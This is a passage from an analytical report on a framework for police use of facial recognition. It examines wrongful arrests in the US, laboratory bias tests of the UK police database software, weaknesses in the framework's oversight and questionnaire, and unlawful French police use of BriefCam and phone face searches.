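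The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly identified as a thief. He was driving home from work when the theft happened. Police searched with an image that the ACLU, which represented him, called "woefully substandard", according to a news report reposted on TechYes. The software still produced a match, and police took it to a witness in a photo line-up. They then got an arrest warrant based solely on the false match and the line-up, as the ACLU of Minnesota explains. In January 2020 they handcuffed Williams in front of his family, and he spent 30 hours in a detention centre. The prosecutor's office later apologised, and the police department acknowledged "sloppy investigative work".

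The Framework's introduction cites this case, without naming Williams, as an example of what can go wrong, but it wrongly dates the arrest to 2018, which appears to be the year of the theft. Yu and Wessler date the arrest to January 2020, and the Framework's source is a news story from June 2020.

The line-up seemed to give the police a second piece of evidence. In this kind of line-up, a witness sees the software's candidate alongside five "filler" photographs of other people. The software chose the candidate from a large database because he resembles the culprit, so he will probably look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who picks him may only be noticing the same resemblance. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way.

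In other cases, officers confirmed the match only by comparing the two photographs themselves. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The Maryland detectives didn't know who had run the search or how. They compared the photographs, thought the two women looked similar and obtained warrants.

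The police often had, or could easily have found, evidence that they had the wrong person. The table gives examples from Yu and Wessler, with details of two cases from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* and The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

| Person arrested | Police force | Evidence pointing to someone else |
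|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint results, which police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | He lived more than 300 miles away, and licence-plate cameras had no record of his car near the scene |
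| Trevis Williams | New York | He was 6 feet 2 inches tall; the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma |

### The "lead only" rule in practice

Principle 1.1 requires police to treat a search result "always only as an investigative lead". Several American forces already had such a rule when they made or sought wrongful arrests. Under New York Police Department policy, a match is not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone. Yet the department's Intelligence Division ran about a third of its roughly 26,000 searches in 2025 without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a software vendor's account of reporting by the news site Patch. Investigators also broke department policy by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins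 for suspects.

According to Osorio's complaint, police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a policy of using face matches only as leads, but a detective identified him as a cheque fraudster from a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed and ruled that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

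There are similar accounts of other forces. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police who treated candidate matches as probable cause instead of investigating them independently. Angela Lipps makes the same allegation against police in Fargo, North Dakota (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four young children, and that she is suing for $10 million. Guariglia, citing a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, writes that officers routinely ignore the rule and arrest the software's most likely match. His organisation campaigns for a ban, but the lawsuits and the New York findings are consistent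 with his account.

One problem with a leads-only rule, which bars arrests based on a match alone, is that it doesn't specify what further evidence is enough. The Detroit officers who arrested Robert Williams had a witness as well as a match. They could have believed that the witness corroborated the lead, even though Williams was in the line-up because the software had picked his face.

### What strict review could have prevented

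None of the American police forces in these cases took part in the Framework's trial, so the arrests don't directly test the publishers' claim. But comparing the cases with the Dutch procedure shows where that procedure could have helped.

An examiner following the Dutch procedure should have rejected Robert Williams's case at step 2 if the image was as poor as the ACLU says. In Kimberlee Williams's case, no trained examiner is known to have checked the result before it went to the police. If the detectives had sent both photographs to examiners who knew nothing about the case, those examiners might have told the two women apart. But Principle 3 covers conclusions that a force issues from its own searches, not matches that detectives receive from a stranger on an email list. A force that took strict review seriously would refuse to act on such a match until its own examiners had checked it.

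However, examiners could not have found most of the evidence in the table. A photograph of a face doesn't show a person's height, home address or pregnancy, and the Dutch procedure sensibly withholds background information from examiners to guard against bias. Someone else therefore has to notice that the candidate lives 300 miles away. If he resembles the suspect closely enough, three careful examiners may all correctly report a possible match.

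The detectives then have to find out whether the candidate could have committed the crime. The publishers expect them to corroborate the lead or discard it, but no principle specifies what counts as corroboration or mentions photo line-ups. Principle 8.4 includes training in how to verify a lead, but only for facial experts and managers. The more general Principle 8.2 covers detectives, since it says everybody in the organisation should understand the technology's limits. Expert review could make a detective more confident in a wrong lead, because three specialists have endorsed it.

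Strict review would therefore probably reduce the number of wrong leads that reach detectives. The publishers don't say how often Dutch or INTERPOL reviewers overturn a first examiner's match, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Their claim about wrongful arrests is harder to accept, because so many of the known failures happened after the search. Detroit addressed one of these failures in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, which bars its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. A force could follow every numbered principle on human review and still let its detectives seek warrants on that basis.

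## How should accuracy and bias be tested?

Better software sends fewer lookalikes to the examiners. Three of the Framework's principles apply to the software's search, before the examiners' review, but none sets a limit on errors. Principle 4 covers the choice of software, Principle 5 covers error and bias, and Principle 7 covers the quality of the photographs.

### Choosing and checking the software

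Under Principle 4 of the proposal by the World Economic Forum and its partners, a police force should buy its software through a standard, open procedure. Vendors should follow technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and submit their algorithms to large independent tests, such as those run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Laboratory tests should model real police work as closely as practical. The force should then choose the vendor with "the best-performing algorithm", report errors to that vendor and plan for regular upgrades.

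The publishers don't define "best-performing". The algorithm that finds the right person most often may not have the fewest false positives or the smallest gap in accuracy between Black and white faces. The standard is also relative, so a poor algorithm would qualify if all the others were worse.

Principle 5 calls for checks before and after deployment. Before deployment, an independent third party should measure how well the software performs on different demographic groups, and both the police and the public should have access to the results. The vendor organises this evaluation, so presumably it also picks the evaluator. The police force should ask vendors how they measure bias, and should also run its own pilot.

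The force should keep checking for errors and bias for as long as it uses the system. It should audit itself regularly, bring in an outside auditor "if possible" and publish the conclusions. Such monitoring can lead a force to pause live deployments, as Essex Police did after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

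### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

The Framework's glossary defines accuracy as the share of results that are correct. A result is correct if the software identifies someone who is in the database, or finds no match for someone who isn't.

The glossary's measure can rank software that never finds anyone above software that finds most of the people it should. Suppose police search for 1,000 people, of whom 10 are in the database. Software that never reports a match is right about the other 990 and scores 99 percent. Software that finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly reports a match for 20 of the 990 is right 979 times (9 + 970) and scores 97.9 percent.

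The National Physical Laboratory avoids this by measuring the two groups separately. Its true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. Its false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return anyone. The product that never reports a match scores 0 percent on both, while the other product scores 90 percent and about 2 percent. A buyer can then decide whether the extra correct matches are worth the extra false positives.

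The glossary also has no category for one serious error. Suppose the cash-machine thief is in the database, but the software reports a stranger instead, who may then come under suspicion. This is not a false positive under the glossary's definition, which covers only people who are missing from the database. It is also not a false negative, because the software has not reported that the thief is missing.

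The error rate reported for facial recognition depends heavily on the denominator, as a dispute in Australia shows. In a five-month live trial, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and received nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. That is an error for less than 0.001 percent of faces scanned, but also one false alert for about every 14 arrests. The first figure matters to a passer-by, while the second matters more to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

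### How errors grow with the database

Even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches when the software makes millions of comparisons. Suppose it reports one false match for every 100,000 comparisons between different people, and police search for someone who isn't on file. A search of one million faces would return about 10 false candidates, and a search of ten million would return about 100. This assumes that the error rate per comparison stays the same, that nobody raises the match threshold as the database grows, and that the candidate list is long enough to show them all.

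To get only one false candidate in every ten searches of the larger database, police would need software that made one false match per 100 million comparisons. A vendor's test on a small database is therefore little help in predicting errors on a national one unless the force knows how errors increase with database size.

### From NIST's 2019 study to British tests

In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. In one-to-many searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive, according to ID Tech Wire. The World Economic Forum and its partners cite the same study as finding that some algorithms had "undetectable" differences in accuracy between racial groups, while others performed worse for people of a particular race or gender. A police force therefore can't judge the product it uses by the industry average. The study is also seven years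 old, and vendors have replaced many of their algorithms since.

The National Physical Laboratory has published more recent tests of products that British police use. It first tested NEC's NeoFace, with the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). ID Tech Wire reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between demographic groups at the Metropolitan Police's settings.

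However, Tony Mansfield, a principal research scientist at the laboratory, told MPs that the system began to show a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds". He believed that the police did not use those thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

### What the laboratory found in 2025

The most troubling results concern the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against the database's roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database gained facial recognition in 2013 and was upgraded in 2021. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

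The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test of this software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a reference database of about 180,000 images. The database was split equally between men and women, and equally among Asian, Black and white people. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

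The laboratory also searched for each volunteer after removing that person's photograph from the database, so that any match would be false. The table gives the results, in percent, of both kinds of search at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
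| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, but the existence of a gap is much more certain. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women. Rates also differed by age, from 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 to 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

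Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a different inequality. The software missed 13.1 percent of Black people who were in the database, 8.7 percent of white people and 2.1 percent of Asian people. A miss may let an offender escape or leave a victim unidentified. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a better compromise because it produced few errors of either kind, and the differences in false positives between groups were too small to be statistically significant.

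The laboratory did not specify which threshold the police used. But the Home Office wrote that the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, so the police were probably using a threshold at which the demographic gaps were already wide. The Home Office said only that the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

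The full database is also more than a hundred times the size of the laboratory's. If false matches grew in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would produce about three per search for someone not on file. This estimate is rough because the real database has a different mix of people. White people probably make up a larger share of it, so their faces would be compared with more similar faces than in the test.

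A false match in these searches harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the demographics of the people falsely matched if police searches followed national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 percent of the top-ranked false candidates, though they accounted for about 1 percent of the arrests. Part of the difference comes from the test database, which had as many Black women as white men. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

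### How police and the Home Office responded

Police leaders first learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the online magazine DESIblitz. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces then successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

A higher threshold would have that effect. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the share of false positives from 32.6 percent to 0.2 percent, while the share of correct identifications fell only from 99.8 to 97.4 percent. Most of the lost "suspects" would therefore have been innocent people. The forces' argument might have been stronger for blurred images, where a higher threshold could lose many more correct matches.

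The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

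By then, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a national facial matching service. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) explains that the department chose Idemia through a competition that included tests of the bidders' algorithms. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, which used the same volunteers, Idemia's software was also less accurate for some demographic groups than others at thresholds outside the range where it made no errors. At a threshold of 7727, it found 97.4 percent of Asian people and 95.2 percent of white people, but 92.5 percent of Black people and 90.2 percent of Black women.

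On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that a new algorithm for retrospective searches would be available to forces from 2027. It did not name the algorithm, which is probably Idemia's. It described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding about Idemia's algorithm, which applies to good photographs and to thresholds within a certain range.

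A perfect score doesn't prove an error rate of zero either. The test images allowed about 3,900 searches for people who weren't in the database. If the true false positive rate were 0.08 percent, software would still complete that many independent searches without a false match about one time in twenty. At that rate, 25,000 searches a month would include up to 20 with a false match. The evidence is weaker still because the laboratory used several photographs of each volunteer, so the searches were not independent.

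According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the existing system's algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### Poor photographs

Stills from security cameras, dashcams and doorbells are often much worse than the laboratory's photographs. Blur, shadow or an awkward angle can hide the details that distinguish faces. Two images of the same person may then get a lower similarity score, so the software misses more matches at the same threshold. Police can lower the threshold to catch those matches, but in the Cognitec test lower thresholds produced more false positives and wider demographic gaps. The published figures don't show how large those gaps would be with poor camera stills.

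Even with good photographs, a small extra face in the background led to a false recognition in a few of the laboratory's searches. The laboratory checked 28 odd results by marking the eyes by hand and running the search again where necessary. Police users had no laboratory to check for odd results, and inspectors found that they had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces.

Under Principle 7.2, an examiner should look at every probe image before the search and reject any that isn't good enough for a person to compare. The publishers warn that requiring a minimum number of pixels between the eyes is often not enough, because a large image can still be blurred or badly lit.

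Principle 7.1 requires similar standards for the reference database and excludes photographs that fall below them. In Scotland, this could remove many people, because a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for forensic facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Excluding these images would prevent some false matches, but police could no longer find those people by their faces. Taking better photographs at the police station would avoid this trade-off. Each force sets its own standard under Principle 7.3, so the same photograph could be acceptable in one country and not in another.

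The publishers also limit how police may alter an image. They distinguish "forensic" changes, such as adjusting brightness and contrast, from "non-forensic" changes, such as turning a head to face the camera or removing a mask, which may add or change facial features. Police may use non-forensic changes only to run the search. For the final comparison, the examiner must use a version with no changes other than forensic ones, and must report those changes alongside the original image.

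Software that removes a mask from a suspect's photograph has to guess what is underneath, and the guess can determine who appears on the candidate list. Comparing candidates with the unaltered photograph prevents an examiner from treating an invented chin as evidence, but a man may be on the list only because his chin resembles the invented one. The unaltered photograph may not contain enough detail to rule that man out, because the mask still hides the suspect's real mouth and chin.

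### Would the Framework have caught the British problem?

A force that followed Principle 5 would probably have discovered the bias sooner. The principle calls for an independent demographic test before deployment, but the Home Office commissioned this one at least a year after the 2021 upgrade. The principle also calls for public access to the results but sets no deadline, and more than a year passed between the warning to police leaders and publication.

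Principle 4.6, on regular upgrades, could also have helped. The Police National Database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had "significantly minimized bias". This claim came from the vendor, but it gave the police good reason to test a newer version.

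Finding the problem might not have stopped the searches. At a threshold of 0.90, the old software produced no false positives for any group, so a vendor could have reported that result while police used a lower threshold. Under Principle 4.4, tests should model real-world conditions, which arguably include the threshold police use, but the publishers don't say so.

Even a force that tested at the right threshold would have no set limit on error or bias to meet. Principle 5 requires it to reduce both "to the greatest extent possible". The Home Office could argue that it had done so, because trained staff checked every result, although human reviewers also make many errors. The questionnaire includes a question on whether an independent organisation has tested the software on different demographic groups. A force could truthfully answer yes even if the test found false positive rates of 9.9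 percent for Black women and 0.04 percent for white people.

A numerical limit would have made the answer harder to avoid. For example, a rule could cap the false positive rate at 1 percent for every demographic group, measured at the threshold police use and on images like theirs. Even on the laboratory's good photographs, the Cognitec software would have failed at a threshold of 0.80. It would also have failed narrowly at 0.85, where its rate for Black women was 1.2 percent. A limit on the ratio between groups' rates would work less well, because one extra error can change the ratio greatly when the lowest rate is close to zero.

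The rule would also need a minimum number of test subjects. The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, but a small test can easily miss a large difference. The laboratory's own figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers. The British government now plans to require independent testing for bias. Without a limit of this kind, a police force could meet that requirement with software that fails the test.

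## What makes a police force follow the framework?

The Framework has no inspectors or penalties of its own, so the World Economic Forum and its partners depend on outsiders to hold the police to it. In Britain, such outsiders included the laboratory that measured the bias in the police software and the data protection regulator, which objected that it had learned of the problem so late. Principles 1, 3 and 9 set out who should oversee the police, how people can complain and what the public should be able to find out. Police forces are meant to use the questionnaire to check themselves.

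### Oversight, complaints and notice

Under Principle 1.4, police should be subject to "effective oversight by bodies with enforcement powers". These or other bodies should hear complaints from citizens and assess whether police work respects human rights. Principle 1.6 adds a right to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Both provisions are in effect addressed to the state, since a police force can't create its own regulator or court. In a country that has neither, the force can do little more than record that they are missing.

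A force has more control over Principle 1.5, but the wording is softer. The force should "consider" setting up an independent ethics committee or having an existing body periodically review how officers use the software, so a force that considers the idea and rejects it has complied. But Principle 2.6 relies on an independent body to authorise live facial recognition, so a force without a committee would need to find another authority to approve live use.

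Under Principle 3.4, a force should verify that people can complain to a competent body or seek redress. People can only do so if they know about the search. Under Principle 3.5, police should tell a person about the search if the software proposed them as a candidate and they were then taken into custody, brought in as a witness or given any other official role in the case. Police need not do so if it would compromise the investigation.

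American police rarely disclose their facial recognition searches, so the notice rule in 3.5 would have helped many of the people they wrongly arrested. But it sets no deadline, so police could comply by giving notice after a guilty plea. It also leaves unclear whether police who withhold notice to protect an investigation must give it once the investigation ends. The notice only has to disclose that a search took place. A defence lawyer would also want the probe image, the other candidates and the examiners' notes, but the rule gives no right to them.

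### What the public should be able to find out

Principle 9.2 lists 14 kinds of information for a police force to publish, including the vendor and software version, the units that can run searches, users' training, the rules on storing images, audit results, and a record of complaints with the force's replies. Some of this would be very useful to outsiders. For example, if British forces had published their software version, anyone could have noticed that it was out of date.

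The list also includes records of searches, such as the number of requests, the number of leads and the types of crime, but not the number of leads that turned out to be wrong. Readers therefore couldn't tell from these records how often a lead pointed to the wrong person. The list also omits the match threshold, although the British tests showed how strongly it affects false positives. A force could choose to publish both under the last item, which covers any other information that may be relevant to the public.

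A force has two further ways to publish less. Principle 9.1 lets it make information available only "on request" instead of permanently. Principle 9.3 allows exceptions to the rules on publication if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Police have good reasons to keep some details of investigations secret, but the force would usually be the first to judge whether an exception applies.

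### The questionnaire

The publishers do not want forces to treat the questionnaire as a one-off exercise. They recommend repeating it, or the relevant parts of it:

- before using facial recognition for the first time;
- before using it for a new purpose;
- after every update to the core algorithm;
- after a change of policy that affects the software, the databases or how officers use the technology.

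None of these is a fixed date. If officers gradually start using the software in ways the written policy doesn't allow, nothing on the list clearly prompts a new assessment, because neither the policy nor the algorithm has changed.

To complete the questionnaire, a force should consult people inside and outside the organisation, including the software vendor, biometric and IT experts, and lawyers. It then reaches one of four conclusions:

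1. It is compliant.
2. It is non-compliant, and explains why.
3. It is non-compliant, and states what it can do to improve.
4. It is non-compliant and cannot act, and explains why not.

The instructions refer to "a single conclusion" about the agency, but it isn't clear whether that means one for each question or one for the whole questionnaire. There is no rule for combining the answers into an overall verdict, so a force that fails on peer review but passes on everything else could reasonably describe its compliance in more than one way. Many of the questions are also open-ended, such as which processes a force has introduced to ensure that it collects probe images lawfully. The publishers don't say how good a process must be to count as compliant.

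The publishers recommend that a force publish the final result with an explanation and a summary, but do not ask for the full answers. Principle 5 is slightly stricter. Under it, forces should publish the conclusions of their internal audits, which may include the questionnaire. Either way, the force assesses itself. The Forum had helped design a certification scheme for its earlier project on airports and railway platforms, but the police version has no equivalent.

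### The 2022 pilot

The publishers tested the 2021 draft with six agencies from five countries: the Brazilian Federal Police, France's Central Directorate of the Judicial Police and National Gendarmerie, the Netherlands Police, New Zealand Police and the Swedish Police Authority. All except the Brazilian force already used facial recognition in operations. The Netherlands Police had also helped write the draft.

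The pilot began in January 2022. The agencies attended three meetings and had four months to complete the questionnaire and comment on the draft. The publishers wanted to know whether the principles and questions were useful and complete. They did not ask how far the agencies complied with the principles, because that was "outside the scope of the exercise".

In the foreword, however, the publishers write that they ran the pilot to ensure that the proposal "can truly work in an operational law enforcement context. And it does." The pilot can show that police officers could understand the questions and found them relevant, but not that a force following the principles makes fewer errors or respects rights better, since nobody compared the agencies' practices with the principles. The revised Framework also doesn't reproduce the six agencies' answers. The publishers ran the project under the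 Chatham House Rule, which prevents participants from revealing who said what, so readers can't tell which agency had which problem.

The publishers do report what the agencies found difficult:

- *Transparency.* Many agencies understood that openness could build public trust, but they had little experience of explaining facial recognition to the public and lacked practical guidance.
- *Training.* Besides the uneven training of users, the publishers concluded that senior officers needed enough training to write internal rules.
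- *Live use.* The agencies needed guidance made for it. The publishers added that police were increasingly searching for faces with mobile devices.

Another difficulty, according to McCarthy of UNICRI, is that field tests of the software may not always be possible. His slides also list plans to design training and explore live use from 2023. These plans were sensible responses to the pilot, but the first serious problem to become public in a pilot country was the more basic one that French police had not established whether their software was legal.

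### BriefCam in France

In *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*, published on 14 November 2023, the investigative news outlet Disclose revealed, citing internal documents from the interior ministry, that police had used video software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015 without declaring it to CNIL, the French data protection authority. In late 2020 a police official suggested not talking about the software because it had not been declared. A police source told Disclose that officers actively used the software's facial recognition function without any control.

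BriefCam is mainly meant to save investigators time by cutting the empty stretches out of long recordings and letting them search for a type of vehicle or a particular T-shirt. The company added facial recognition in a November 2018 update, after the first French purchases.

The interior ministry asked three government inspectorates to investigate. *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 563 uses of BriefCam, 177 by the police between 2015 and 2023 and 386 by the gendarmerie in 2022 and 2023 alone. The inspectors learned of only one in which anyone had turned on facial recognition, and concluded that the function had not been "actively used".

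That conclusion rests on what the police and gendarmerie told the inspectors. The software deletes its logs after 365 days, and the logs never recorded which functions an officer had used. The inspectors were convinced that the services had answered in good faith, but acknowledged that much of what they were told depended on officers' memories. One anonymous source is weak evidence of widespread use, but the inspectors had no technical means of ruling out such use.

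The one known case dates from the riots of summer 2023. Investigators compared faces in seized video with photographs of people who might have taken part, including photographs from the national police records database. The software found some of these people in the street. Further investigation ruled out their involvement in the violence, and the police did not arrest them.

This was much like the museum search in the Framework, but French law did not allow it with this software. At the time, French law authorised facial recognition in criminal investigations only with the records database.

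The case also shows a gap in Principle 3.5. The police knew the names of the people the software had recognised, and had used an unlawful search to establish where they were on a particular day. But the police apparently gave these people no official role in the case, so the principle would not have required anyone to tell them about the search.

According to Duthe and colleagues, investigators had never mentioned BriefCam in a case file or asked a magistrate for permission to use it, although French law requires both for software of this type. Most of the cases in which they used it did not involve facial recognition, but the right to a remedy in Principle 1.6 is of little use to a defendant who doesn't know that the police used the tool.

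### The regulator's decision

After its own investigation, the regulator CNIL found in *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* that the interior ministry had used video analysis software without making the required declarations or first assessing its impact on privacy. It also found that the ministry had broken the law by using facial recognition in summer 2023 and by failing to prevent officers from using the function.

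The units that CNIL inspected included the gendarmerie's central criminal intelligence service, which appears to have supplied the gendarmerie's representative in the 2022 pilot. The service had used BriefCam since 2018. It said that the facial recognition function arrived the same year as the pilot, in an update that the ministry had not requested.

The service told the inspectors that the function had been used only once and was closer to a search for people of similar appearance. CNIL disagreed, based on a document it received after the inspection. The inspectors could not examine the system because the service had removed the equipment in March 2024, two months before their visit.

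CNIL issued a reminder of the ministry's legal obligations and a formal notice, but no fine. The ministry had two months to submit the missing declarations and impact assessments and to block the facial recognition functions. If it failed, CNIL could begin penalty proceedings.

The questionnaire might not have revealed the problem even if the service had answered honestly. A force is supposed to repeat it after updating its facial recognition system, but this service regarded BriefCam as a new video analysis tool, not as facial recognition. An inventory of all software that can compare faces would have been a better starting point, but the Framework doesn't call for one.

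### Face searches by phone

BriefCam was a specialist tool, with only 57 licences in operation in early 2024. The next controversy concerned phones that the interior ministry issues to all police officers and gendarmes. In March 2026 Disclose reported that officers were using them to photograph people during identity checks and search for their faces in the national police records database. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* summarises the findings. The database holds 9 million frontal portraits and records of 17 million people whom police had arrested or accused. Its search software comes from Cognitec, which also supplied the software that British police use.

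French law allows specially authorised officers to consult the database in an investigation, but not to search it for a face during an ordinary identity check. Disclose spoke to six people in Paris, Marseille and Lyon whom police had photographed in the previous four years, in some cases without their consent. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which police in Marseille photographed an 18-year-old apprentice pastry chef and never asked for his papers. They let him go when the search showed he was in the country legally.

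Face searches in the database rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly 1 million in 2024. Nobody knows how many were unlawful, and some of the growth may have come from lawful investigations. Principle 9 recommends publishing figures on the type of crime behind each search, which would help to distinguish lawful searches from unlawful ones. In April 2026 an opposition member of parliament asked the government for a breakdown of lawful and unlawful searches (Bernalicis, in *Reconnaissance faciale policière*).

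The police's own inspectorate had warned in a 2023 report that officers frequently used the records database during street identity checks, and that access by phone could lead to more unjustified searches, according to *Usage prohibé de logiciels de reconnaissance faciale par les forces de l'ordre*, a question from Martin, another opposition member. In October 2024 CNIL reprimanded two ministries because too many of the database's records were inaccurate, according to La Quadrature du Net's *fiche TAJ*. The EU's highest court has also ruled against French police practices for collecting biometric data, according to EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling*.

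*L'Essor de la Gendarmerie*, a newspaper about the force, gave the gendarmerie's account, which Biometric Update also summarises. The newspaper denied that the tool was used for mass surveillance and said it helped with investigations. It said that only officers with judicial authorisation could use facial recognition, and that the function reached the phones only in 2025, whereas Disclose dated it to January 2022. An internal memo told users to review the suggested photographs carefully and not to treat a result as evidence. In December 2025 the gendarmerie introduced a monitoring tool to reduce illicit access to its files.

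These safeguards may well limit abuse, but the newspaper did not deny the central allegation. It said the tool's uses include identity checks on people who have no identification with them or refuse to show it. Bernalicis, by contrast, quotes the interior minister telling the Senate that the practice was not legal. He also cites an internal instruction from February 2022 that made the function available on the phones, which supports Disclose's account of the date.

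The practice would also be hard to reconcile with the Framework, because its authorisation rule for real-time use covers street searches by phone. An officer who looks carefully at the suggested photographs is also not a substitute for a trained examiner.

The searches apparently continued after the minister's statement. Léaument, a third opposition member, wrote in *Reconnaissance faciale*, a question to the government, that a second Disclose investigation in July 2026 had found officers who said they still used the function every day, and that some had received no recent instruction to stop. The investigation also reported misidentifications. A young woman allegedly spent several weeks in immigration detention after police confused her with somebody else, and prosecutors allegedly pursued an environmental activist under a false identity. The ministry told La Brèche that the law permits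 facial recognition in the records database after the event, and that the police and gendarmerie regularly remind their officers of the rules. Disclose's reporter told the magazine that CNIL had begun checking how officers use the phones.

France's justice minister announced that facial recognition would be used to identify participants in a current protest movement, according to *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), published in November by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigns for a ban. The framework's Principle 1.1 would allow such searches only within a lawful investigation, and taking part in a protest is not in itself a reason to open one.

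### The other four agencies

The French record may not be typical of the pilot group. In 2019, the Dutch justice minister told parliament that existing safeguards were strong enough, but he still requested privacy, ethical and human rights assessments before he would authorise any new use or trial of facial recognition. French police, by contrast, began using BriefCam years before they assessed its impact. The minister's request does not show how thorough the Dutch assessments were.

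In February 2021, before the pilot, the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview AI unlawfully. The fine is not evidence against the Framework, which did not yet exist, but it shows that the publishers were testing their text with at least one force that had recently broken the law on facial recognition. Had the pilot covered compliance, an obvious question would have been how that force now controls access to outside databases.

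By 2022, the Brazilian Federal Police had only run trials of facial recognition, while New Zealand Police were already using it in operations. A court in São Paulo had blocked the technology's use in the public transport system in 2021, but that case did not concern the federal police. None of this shows how the four agencies behaved after the pilot. The questionnaires they worked on in 2022 would be a useful baseline for finding out.

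### Did the pilot make a difference?

Taking part in the pilot did not guarantee that a force would comply with the Framework or the law. The gendarmerie unlawfully searched the riot footage in the summer of 2023, about a year after the trial and several months after the publishers released the revised text. Reports of illegal searches by phone continued into 2026.

It is much harder to say what the French agencies would have done without the Framework. They might have used BriefCam's facial recognition function more often. The head of the national police banned the function in February 2023, three months after the revised Framework came out, and the pilot could have made the police more alert to the risk. But the ministry's lawyers had settled the software's legal status only a month before the ban, which explains it more directly. The gendarmerie also took part in the pilot but evidently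 issued no reminder about the function, since Duthe and colleagues report that only one of the two forces did.

The pilot may also have reached too few people to change much. The World Economic Forum lists four French participants, all from technical or criminal records units. A patrol officer in Marseille with a new search function on his phone had probably never heard of these participants or the Framework.

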